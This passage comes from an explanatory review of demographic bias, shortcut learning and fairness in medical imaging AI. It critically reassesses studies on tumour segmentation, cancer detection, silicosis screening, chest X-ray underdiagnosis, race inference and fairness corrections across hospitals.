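When the training sets were the same size, three models scored 5 to 13 points lower on the African scans than on the Dutch ones, and two scored slightly higher. Adding 625 Dutch training cases raised the U-Net's score by 20 points, almost three times the original gap between its Dutch and African scores. Comparing 0.55 in Africa with 0.82 in the Netherlands would have shown a 27-point gap, mostly because of the larger Dutch training set.

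However, this was mostly not a test of transfer. The first three models were trained on the same collection they were tested on, so their results show how hard each collection is to learn from, not how a model trained in Rotterdam would perform in Lagos. MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 were tested on both collections without local training, and they had opposite results. They were also given a box around the tumour derived from the expert's own outline, which no clinic could provide.

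Matching the sizes did not remove other differences between the collections. About a third of the African cases were not gliomas, the type of tumour in the Dutch collection. BraTS-Africa does not record patients' age or sex, so researchers cannot use it to test whether either is a cause of the failures.

The second task was to tell people with dementia from healthy people, using scans of 50 Nigerians and 97 Americans. BrainIAC had an AUC of 0.85 on the Nigerian scans and 0.80 on the American ones, while the other three foundation models scored 3 to 9 points lower on the Nigerian scans. These differences are too small to interpret, because even if all 50 Nigerians had been in a single test, an AUC of 0.85 would have had a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

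The Nigerians with dementia and the healthy ones also differed greatly in age. Brains change with age, so a model could have separated the two groups partly by age-related changes. In that case, 0.85 overstates how well it detects dementia.

Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the foundation models have no inherent bias against African cohorts. Their data support the weaker conclusion that any disadvantage was not consistent across models. They also cite earlier work in which models trained on standard datasets performed worse on scans from sub-Saharan Africa.

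### Patient group and scan protocol in cancer detection

*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 85,355 abdominal CT scans from six sources in several countries and recorded the patients' age, sex and race where possible, along with the scan protocol. It then tested 12 existing models for detecting pancreatic tumours, without retraining them.

The scanning protocol made a large difference. For many CT scans, staff inject a dye that makes tumours easier to distinguish from healthy tissue. Venous scans are taken after the dye has passed through the arteries and spread more evenly through the organs. In the Northern Californian data, the best model overall, MedNeXt, found 71.4% of tumours in venous scans (20 of 28) but only 13.9% in scans without dye (5 of 36), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Ten of the 12 models found a smaller share of tumours without dye. Doctors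 choose the protocol to suit the patient, so the two groups of patients may also have differed, but the poor contrast between tumour and healthy tissue without dye is enough to explain much of the loss.

The results by age look equally dramatic, and a good part of them is an effect of prevalence. *BenchX* emphasises the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

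TP is the number of tumours found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tumours missed. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that F1 changes with prevalence even if the model does not. The U-Net's results in an American cohort illustrate this:

| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence implied by the scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 62.5% | 65.0% | About 20% | 41.0% |
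| 60 to 80 | 76.0% | 65.2% | About 86% | 83.6% |

If 86% of the younger patients had also had tumours, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, their F1 would have been about 74%. Prevalence therefore accounts for roughly 33 points of the 43-point gap between the age groups. The remaining difference matters to patients because the model missed more tumours in younger people. Chen and colleagues suggest that tumours are harder to outline in younger patients because their organs are smaller.

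The racial results are based on very few cancers. *BenchX* describes the racial disparities as severe and systemic, and most of the models had a sensitivity of 0% in Black patients in the Stanford cohort. But every model's sensitivity in that group was either 0% or 50%, and the F1 scores are consistent only with a total of two tumours. A model with a true sensitivity of 50% would miss both a quarter of the time. For Pacific Islanders, the figures are consistent with a single tumour. In the American cohort used for the age comparison, which had about 20 tumours in each group, MedNeXt did better in Black patients, finding 55.0% of their tumours compared with 42.9% in White patients. With so few tumours, that difference could easily be due to chance too.

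The main analyses also examine one factor at a time. If one racial group had more scans without contrast dye, its tumours would be harder to find for a reason unrelated to race. Comparing groups scanned with the same protocol would rule out that explanation but leave even fewer cancers in each comparison.

### Disease mix, labels and image detail in former gold miners

Former gold miners in southern Africa have high rates of both tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Silicosis can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray or hide it. It is nearly absent from public X-ray collections, so models trained on them have had little chance to learn to tell the two diseases apart.

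*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 test of commercial software on these miners. The systems separated abnormal X-rays from normal ones with AUCs above 0.90. When they had to pick out tuberculosis from a mixture that included silicosis and cases of both diseases, the best AUC was 0.81. The software and the source of the X-rays were the same, and only the comparison changed, as in Akhtar and colleagues' tests with healthy and sick comparison patients.

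Some of that loss may come from errors in the reference standard. The 2020 test used 330 X-rays, mostly from a compensation archive, and treated the compensation panel's decisions as the correct answers, so any disagreement counted against the program even if the panel was wrong. People also find it hard to tell silicosis from tuberculosis. *A short guide on the radiologic features of silicosis and silicotuberculosis*, from South Africa's National Institute for Occupational Health (NIOH), cites a study of silica-exposed miners in which chest X-rays had a specificity of only 41% for active tuberculosis.

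A later study, *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease* (Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues, 2022), measured the effect of labels almost by itself. It used 501 X-rays from screening days for former miners at three rural sites, rather than clear examples chosen from an archive. One specialist read every image, and two others read them together and agreed on an answer. Software built for silicosis had an AUC of 0.908 against the single specialist and 0.861 against the pair. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 77.0% and 63.6%, respectively. The patients, X-ray equipment, images and software scores were the same in both comparisons, so the difference of nearly five points in AUC came from the change of reader alone.

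The definition of silicosis may also have mattered. When Ehrlich and colleagues stopped counting borderline cases as silicosis, the AUC against the pair rose from 0.861 to 0.903, though this could be due to chance. The study also found that software made for the disease in question detected it well in a difficult population of people with a mixture of illnesses, including under field conditions.

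Low image resolution can also cause failures. When Terespolsky and colleagues halved the resolution of the X-rays, accuracy for silicosis fell by as much as 5%, while accuracy for tuberculosis stayed the same or rose slightly. Silicosis often appears as fine nodules, which can blur away in a smaller image. Developers routinely shrink X-rays before training, as Irvin and colleagues did, and a size that works for large, obvious signs may remove the evidence of a disease they weren't considering.

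### What a picture of image clusters can prove

The same team also tried to show that a public model trained abroad represents the miners' X-rays as a separate kind of image. The model's neural network converts each X-ray into a list of numbers. A method called t-SNE then plots each list as a dot on a flat map, where images with similar lists tend to be close together. The researchers mapped X-rays from their collection of about 2,000 miners together with an international tuberculosis dataset that contains no African images.

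On the map, the miners' X-rays form their own cluster. Images with tuberculosis lie apart from those without it in the international data, but the two are mixed together in the miners' cluster. Terespolsky and colleagues infer that the features the model learned do not generalise to the miners.

The map is good evidence that the network's numbers differ between the two sources, but it doesn't show why. The miners differ from the international patients in their work history, other diseases and X-ray equipment. Their labels differ too, since most of their tuberculosis was inactive and a panel judged it from X-rays. Any of these differences could produce a separate cluster. Zech and colleagues trained networks that could identify a patient's hospital almost perfectly from features unrelated to illness.

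Sick and healthy miners overlap on the t-SNE map, but they may still be separable in the full list of numbers. t-SNE squeezes hundreds of dimensions into two, keeping close neighbours together but distorting larger distances. The neat separation of the international images may also be misleading. Their dataset combines several collections, and if the sick and healthy patients came from different ones, the network could have separated them by source. Terespolsky and colleagues relied on a visual comparison. Calculating the model's AUC on the miners would directly test whether it can tell sick miners from healthy ones.

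### How to find a shortcut

Many of these differences do harm through shortcuts. A feature becomes a shortcut only if it predicts the diagnosis in the training data and the model can detect it in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) turns those two conditions into a test called G-AUDIT. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed it to examine a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The paper began as a preprint and has since appeared in npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

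For each recorded attribute A, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, G-AUDIT first calculates how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The researchers adjust the result for the number of categories, so that 0 means A provides no information about the diagnosis and 1 means A fully determines it. They then train a network to guess A from the image. Detectability measures how much its guesses reveal about the true value of A. Disease can also be a clue to A. For example, if one clinic sees most of the cancers, a network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer. To prevent this, the researchers train separate networks on images of sick and healthy patients.

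They applied the test to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

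The highest risks are unrelated to the patient. Image size probably matters because it reveals the camera or the clinic, and a network could still infer the original size after the researchers had cropped and resized every image. ICT&Health gives the example of two clinics with different cameras, one treating mostly high-risk patients and the other general skin complaints. If one of them often puts a ruler beside the lesion, a model can learn to associate rulers with cancer. That cue is missing when someone photographs a mole with a phone.

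Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much an attribute with a utility of only 0.05 could affect a model's performance. They added an artificial mark with about the same utility as the real attributes to the images and trained a model on them. In the test images, they reversed the mark's association with the label to mislead the model as much as possible. The AUC fell by about 20 points. This is a worst case, since a real hospital is unlikely to reverse every association, and it does not show that a model trained on the original images relies on year or size.

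Skin colour's utility of zero means that it did not predict malignancy in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have helped a model. A model may still fail on dark-skinned patients if the collection has few of them, because it has not learned what their cancers look like. G-AUDIT is designed to find misleading associations and can miss such gaps in the data.

The test can also rank only the attributes that people recorded, so it cannot rank rulers if nobody noted which photographs contained them. An attribute with high scores may be a legitimate clue, as age is for many cancers, so a doctor has to judge the results. The basic method has some experimental support. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) planted nearly invisible marks in images, trained hundreds of models and found that an earlier version of the method reliably identified the marks that misled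 the models.

### Looking for shortcuts inside a trained model

Another approach is to examine a model after training. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* with MedCLIP, a foundation model that links chest X-rays with text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network and trained each to detect a disease without changing the network. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread over the whole image affects a network's confidence at shallow depths, while a small object affects it at greater depths. The researchers looked for the same patterns with real shortcuts.

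For pneumothorax, a common shortcut is the chest drain used to treat it. A model that relies on drains will detect pneumothorax in patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss it in those who have not. In an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, a conventional network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For MedCLIP, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812. MedCLIP could still be using the shortcut despite its smaller gap, because drains cannot help a model rank patients within a group where everyone has one.

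In the probes, confidence rose sharply from the 13th depth onwards, and among patients without pneumothorax it was higher for those with a drain. This is consistent with the model detecting drains. But the researchers measured confidence as the distance from a probability of 0.5, which doesn't show whether a confident answer was right or wrong.

The effect of scanner type was harder to assess. In the Spanish training images, pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on Philips machines as on the other manufacturer's, so a model could improve its predictions by recognising the machine. The model's confidence rose in the early layers of the network, as it had with artificial noise. However, the other manufacturer's test images included only four cases of pneumothorax and carried a letter "R" that a model might recognise as an object. Pedersen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their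 graphs which kind of shortcut it was.

Errors in the data limit the study further. Software had supplied the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax. When the researchers checked five of these images, they found drains in three that the software had marked as having none. They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, can reveal an obvious shortcut. Terespolsky and colleagues show a heat map for a model with 95.46% accuracy on a public dataset. The model had relied on a letter "J" in the corner of the X-ray. Another model, with 80.22% accuracy, had focused on the real nodule. With only one image per model, we can't tell how often either model did this.

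Detection tools also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* tested several detection methods, which it combines, on data with no shortcut, and some reported one every time. A positive result from any of these tools is a reason to run an experiment that changes only the suspected feature.

### An experiment that would isolate a demographic cause

Suppose a tuberculosis model misses more cases in country B than in country A, and researchers suspect the patients' ancestry is the reason. To test this, they would need to recruit patients from both populations at the same clinics and X-ray them all on the same type of machine with the same settings. If a clinic has two machines, staff should assign patients to them at random. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly advises that the choice of scanner for microscope images should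 not depend on the patient's age.

The researchers would diagnose everyone using the same laboratory culture method. They would match patients with tuberculosis by age, sex, HIV status, past tuberculosis and the amount of bacteria in their sputum, and those without it by their other lung diseases. They would then apply one unchanged model and threshold to everyone.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the study would need about 680 people with tuberculosis from each population. For a fall from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 from each.

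A gap could remain because the model has seen too few people from population B or because their disease is harder to see. To separate these explanations, the researchers would train one model on patients from A and another on the same number from B, using images from the same machines, and test both models on both populations.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears after matching | Equipment, labels, severity or other illnesses caused it |
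| Each model does best on the population it learned from | The images differ between the populations, and training on both should help |
| Both models miss more cases in B | The disease is harder to see in B, or the matching missed something |

Editing images is an easier way to vary one factor. *RadEdit* (2023) uses an image-generating model to alter medical images, imitating changes in how images are acquired, how disease appears or which patients are included. This keeps everything else about the patient the same, but the realism of the edited images depends on the generator. If the generator was trained on the same public collections, it also may not accurately show how disease looks in the populations missing from them.

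The choice of what to match also determines what counts as a demographic cause. If people in country B reach a clinic later because they are poor, matching by severity removes the resulting difference in severity from the comparison. This is appropriate for studying the effect of ancestry, but a hospital in B has to treat patients as they arrive, so it also needs the unmatched result.

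## Are some patient groups served worse, and does the model cause the gap?

Tuberculosis software that uses one threshold for everyone tends to miss more cases in women and people with HIV. The debate about such gaps in chest X-ray models more broadly grew out of a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained the same type of neural network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on the NIH collection and on all three combined (707,626 images of 129,819 patients).

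They measured underdiagnosis as the share of each group's sick patients whom the model labelled "No Finding", with the same threshold for every group.

In the Boston images (MIMIC-CXR), the rate was higher in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still in people who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were in people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, found that models detected disease less often in women in all four of its datasets.

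Only the Boston data allowed a comparison by race or insurance. The groups with the highest rates by sex and age were:

| Training and test data | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Female | 0–20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | Female | 20–40 |
| NIH (Maryland) | Male | Over 80 |
| All three combined | Female | 0–20 |

The NIH result is the reverse of the others. The NIH test set had few patients over 80, and its patients were unusual because the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying. Even so, other hospitals cannot assume that the groups with the most errors in Boston will also have the most errors among their own patients.

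Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. This pattern rules out random error, but it also appears whenever one group's scores are all slightly higher or lower than another's, as in the earlier example of the paler X-rays. Such a shift can have many causes.

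### Could the data produce the gap?

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study could not show whether the models were biased. The groups differed in age and in how often they were sick. In CheXpert, 7% of images of White women over 40 had no finding, compared with 9% for Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%. With differences this large, Bernhardt and colleagues expected a single threshold to give unequal error rates even if the link between image and disease were the same in every group.

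As with the tuberculosis software, prevalence alone cannot explain a difference in missed disease if sick patients' X-rays look alike in both groups. Here the X-rays probably differed, because "No Finding" separates healthy people from people with any of several diseases, and the mix of diseases can vary between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that sick patients whom their models wrongly cleared were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have pleural effusion. Counts in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) imply that effusion appeared in 38% of White patients' abnormal images in Boston and 27% of Black patients'. The sick Black patients were therefore less likely to have a disease that the models were less likely to miss.

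The second part of the objection is that the labels may be wrong. Suppose 100 people in a group are sick, and doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that copies the doctors' mistake will agree with the labels, so the test will show no error. A model that correctly flags all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. As Bernhardt and colleagues point out, testing against such labels can hide a model's unfairness or make a fair model look unfair. In this example, though, the wrong labels could hide underdiagnosis or make a correct model appear to overdiagnose, but they would not by themselves make it appear to underdiagnose.

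The software that extracted the labels also introduces errors. For "No Finding" in CheXpert, its F1 score against radiologists was 0.76. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a later test that compared four labelling programs with three radiologists. The programs' errors varied with patients' age, so some of the measured age gap could come from the labels.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made a similar objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* that year. They had already argued in their original paper that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model labels healthy is worse off whatever the reason. They also acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases,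 and warned that a model could amplify them.

That position is right about harm. A young Black woman sent home with pneumonia is harmed even if the prevalence in her group explains the error. But Bernhardt and colleagues were right that the 2021 experiment could not identify the cause, and the appropriate remedy depends on the cause.

### What remains after matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues, including all three of these critics, then tested the explanation. They trained models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and drew new test sets from the same images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The table shows the share of sick patients the models missed.

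| Error | White, original | Black, original | White, matched | Black, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick but labelled "No Finding", Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick but labelled "No Finding", Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Stanford | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Boston | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Matching removed the "No Finding" gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston, but left the effusion gap almost unchanged. In Boston, the model separated patients with effusion from those without it at least as well among Black patients as among White patients. It also gave Black patients fewer false alarms, so their scores were probably just lower. At Stanford, its AUC for effusion after matching was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, which suggests it was also slightly worse at separating Black patients with effusion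 from those without it.

When Glocker and colleagues tested each model on the other hospital's images, the gaps stayed about the same size. A model trained in Boston had roughly the same racial gaps on Stanford's images as a model trained at Stanford. This suggests that the gaps come from the patients and labels in the test data rather than from something peculiar to one training set. But the two training sets could share a bias, because similar software labelled them.

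### Ranking or threshold?

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 117 chest X-ray models. They trained a simple classifier for each pairing of nine existing image networks with 13 findings. They gave each classifier one threshold, set to find 80% of cases in the validation data, and then compared racial groups within each hospital.

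| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the median false alarm rate was lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients (13% vs. 28%), but so was the median sensitivity (50% vs. 70%). The differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant, but most findings are uncommon, so sensitivity is harder to compare than the false alarm rate.

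The gaps did not depend on the networks' first stage of training. Lotfinia and colleagues trained further networks on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and the median gap in false alarms was 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for networks trained on the ordinary mix. The gap was 9.3 for a network with random weights, which had no such training. The cause must therefore lie in the images, the labels or the final classifier, and collecting more balanced data for the first stage would probably not remove the gap.

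These results do not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every racial group, because they could have missed a real gap of a few points in AUC. In Boston, a difference typically had to exceed about eight points to be statistically significant. The median difference was six points, only slightly more than chance would produce.

Pooling images from different hospitals can create a racial gap in measured performance. When the researchers pooled the test images, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so comparing racial groups partly meant comparing hospitals. A multi-country benchmark could easily have the same problem on a larger scale.

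For age, however, 64 models had a significant difference in AUC within hospitals, so the ranking of patients itself was less accurate at some ages. Age also explained most of the insurance gaps, since Medicare mainly covers people over 65 and Medicaid patients are much younger. Of the models, 116 had significant gaps in false alarms between insurance groups, but only 18 did when the researchers compared patients of similar age.

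Studies can also find a racial gap that doesn't exist if they treat every image as a separate patient, because many patients have several similar X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random, so that no true racial difference remained. A test that made this mistake still reported a difference in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together.

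### Do models that learn from reports have smaller gaps?

Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels, which could in principle spare them some labelling errors. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, which was trained on the Boston images. For an external test, they used 39,053 physician-labelled images from PadChest, the Spanish collection. They examined the 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUC of at least 0.7.

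For 31 of the 48, the share of cases missed differed by more than five percentage points between women and men. For 45 of the 48, it differed by more than 20 points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80.

The age result is much stronger evidence than the sex result. A finding with about 100 cases, half in each sex, would show a gap of more than five points about half the time even if the model were equally accurate for both. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, and the paper reports a confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. With only 102 images, the margin of error should be closer to 15 or 20 points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain 45 age gaps of over 20 points, although some individual figures are still unreliable. For example, the gap for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck) was 100 points because the model missed all of them in one age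 group and none in the other, but one of those groups was probably tiny.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings, but its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. This suggests that the images alone do not make such large gaps unavoidable. However, other radiologists supplied the reference standard, so a bias that radiologists share would not count against the three readers. Also, if Black patients were as rare in the test set as in the whole collection, they accounted for only about 36 images. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, greatly overstate the evidence from so few patients, because they seem to come from comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same images.

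Learning from reports did not reliably reduce the gaps. On Boston images, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model with similar accuracy, but on the four other collections its gaps were generally larger.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested CheXzero and five similar models on 8,950 Boston images. They found clear gaps by age but mostly smaller ones by sex and race. Results for Asian patients and people aged 18 to 25 varied widely between models, probably because few patients in these groups had each disease. These findings are more compatible with those of Yang, Liu and colleagues than they first appear to be, because Sourget and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients, while Yang, Liu and colleagues counted missed cases at a threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern,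 with age affecting the ranking and race and sex mostly affecting errors at the threshold.

A model can serve every group badly even when the gaps between groups are small. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, 2026) found that a standard model missed about two-thirds of rare-disease cases on Vietnamese X-rays. Closing the gap between men and women would still have left most of those patients undiagnosed.

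### Models can infer race from an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other images, even after heavy filtering has removed much of the detail. Radiologists cannot normally do this. In the CheXzero study, three radiologists guessed race from 480 X-rays barely better than chance, while a simple classifier using CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Nobody has established which parts of the image carry the information.

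Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the features of a network trained only to detect disease. This raised the worry that such networks use race as a shortcut. If Black patients in the training data were diagnosed less often, for example because of unequal care, a model could learn to give them lower disease scores.

The fact that race can be predicted from a network's internal values does not show that its diagnosis depends on race. A network turns an image into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer computes the disease score as a weighted sum, w·h. To test whether h contains information about race, researchers keep h and train new weights, u, to predict race from u·h. Whether the diagnosis uses that information depends on w, which this test doesn't examine. For example, if h has two numbers, the first reflecting disease and the second race, then with w =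 (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the new weights predict race perfectly even though the disease score doesn't use the second number.

Glocker and colleagues showed the problem by applying the same test to networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. The table gives the AUC for identifying each group in CheXpert.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
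| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network never trained on medical images gave almost the same result as the disease model. The X-ray itself contains the information, and nearly any detailed summary of the image preserves some of it. The same caution applies to models for skin and eye diseases, from which Yang and colleagues (2024) could also recover age, race or sex.

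Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. The directions in the feature space h that best separated the races were largely unrelated to the one that separated sick from healthy patients, and adding race to the training did not improve disease detection. This suggests that the diagnosis made little use of race, but does not rule it out. The score for pleural effusion still differed between Black and White patients, and effusion is the condition for which the gap remained after matching. A plot that shows no separation by race is also weak evidence that the features contain no information about it. Sourget and colleagues saw no separation by race, sex or age in their plots, yet simple classifiers could recover all three from the same features.

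To show that a diagnosis uses race, researchers would have to change the racial information in h, keep the disease information fixed, and check whether the disease score changes. That is difficult when nobody knows what the racial information consists of.

### Skin tone

Skin images are the clearest case of a patient's appearance changing the picture. Lotfinia and colleagues used 5,000 images to test eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. They grouped the images by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and found no significant difference between types in AUC, sensitivity or false alarms.

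This is weak reassurance, because only 689 of the images showed skin types V and VI, and a difference in AUC had to exceed about seven points to count as significant. A five-point drop in dark-skinned patients would matter in a clinic but could easily have gone undetected.

The result was different for outlining lesions, where a model was less accurate on darker skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review by Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, summarises a study by Benčević and colleagues that compared a model's outlines with reference outlines. The Dice score, which measures their overlap, was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. The two results are compatible, since a model can judge whether a lesion is malignant without tracing its edge accurately. But a system that measures a mole's size or border from such an outline would be less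 reliable on dark skin.

### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

Suppose we apply the invented model from the clinic example, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, to two groups of 1,000 people each. The disease affects 40% of group A and 10% of group B, the same rate as in the clinic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 120 of 600 | 180 of 900 |
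| Chance that a flagged person is sick | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a cleared person is sick | 7.7% | 1.4% |

Sick people have the same chance of being detected in both groups, and healthy people have the same chance of a false alarm, so the model is fair in that sense. It is still unfair to group B because a positive result there is much less likely to be correct, and two in three flagged people would have unnecessary further tests.

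The conflict follows from the earlier formula for positive predictive value. With the same symbols, the odds that a flagged person is sick are

[Se / (1 − Sp)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If the first factor is the same in both groups but the second is not, the odds must differ unless the model never produces a false alarm.

Group B would need a higher threshold for its positive results to be as reliable as group A's. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, raising the chance that a flagged person is sick from 33% to 75% would cut sensitivity in group B from 90% to about 52%, so the model would miss almost half of the group's sick members.

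Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found an example of this in their 2021 study. Their models cleared a larger share of sick young people than of sick old people, but a cleared young person was less likely to be ill than a cleared old person, because so few young people were ill. The models therefore disadvantaged the young by the first measure and favoured them by the second. The researchers gave priority to underdiagnosis, but a programme with very few confirmatory tests might reasonably give more weight to how likely a positive result is to be correct.

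Even setting a separate threshold for each group may not equalise both sensitivity and specificity. Each group has a curve showing the combinations of the two rates that its thresholds can produce, and both rates can be equal only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may not meet at a useful point if the model ranks patients less accurately in one age group than in another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the remaining way to equalise both rates is to randomise some of the model's answers, which deliberately makes it worse for the group it serves best.

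## Does a fairness correction made at one site hold at another?

Developers can train a model so that its error rates differ less between patient groups. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues tested whether that improvement holds at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks on the Boston images (MIMIC-CXR), one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 sets of training settings and three random starting points.

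The tasks were to detect pleural effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and "No Finding". The researchers grouped patients by age, by race, by sex, and by race and sex combined. The fairness gap was the difference in underdiagnosis between two groups, such as people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80.

### How the corrections work

Ordinary training, one of the six methods, minimises the average penalty over all images. A group that supplies 5% of the images has little effect on that average, so the network can do badly on it at little cost. One remedy is to give such groups more weight. The ReSample method draws training images so that every group appears equally often. GroupDRO instead adjusts the weights as training goes on:

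new weight of a group ∝ old weight × exp(η × average penalty in that group)

Here η sets how quickly the weights change. The weight of the group with the highest penalty grows fastest, so training focuses most on the patients for whom the network currently performs worst.

Another remedy is to remove information about the group from h, the list of numbers from which the network computes its disease score. A method called DANN trains a second network, the adversary, to guess the patient's group from h. The main network learns to detect the disease and to make the adversary fail, by minimising

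disease penalty − λ × adversary's penalty

where λ sets how much the second aim counts. If the adversary can only guess at random, the disease scores have the same distribution in every group. CDANN runs the same contest separately among patients with and without the disease, so the network can keep a difference that arises only because the disease is more common in one group. The last method, MA, averages the network's weights over the course of training and ignores groups altogether.

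### Fairer in Boston, but not always elsewhere

The corrections worked on new images from Boston. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC. But for "No Finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration differences between groups, with correlations from −0.45 for race and sex together to −0.85 for age. A hospital that acts on the stated probabilities could treat the groups less equally after the correction.

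Yang and colleagues then tested the models on CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, a smaller American set labelled only for pneumothorax. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. That is compatible with the reshuffling of closely matched models described earlier, because these networks varied much more in quality. Fairness was less predictable across the 16 pairs of task and patient grouping:

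| Correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and elsewhere | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

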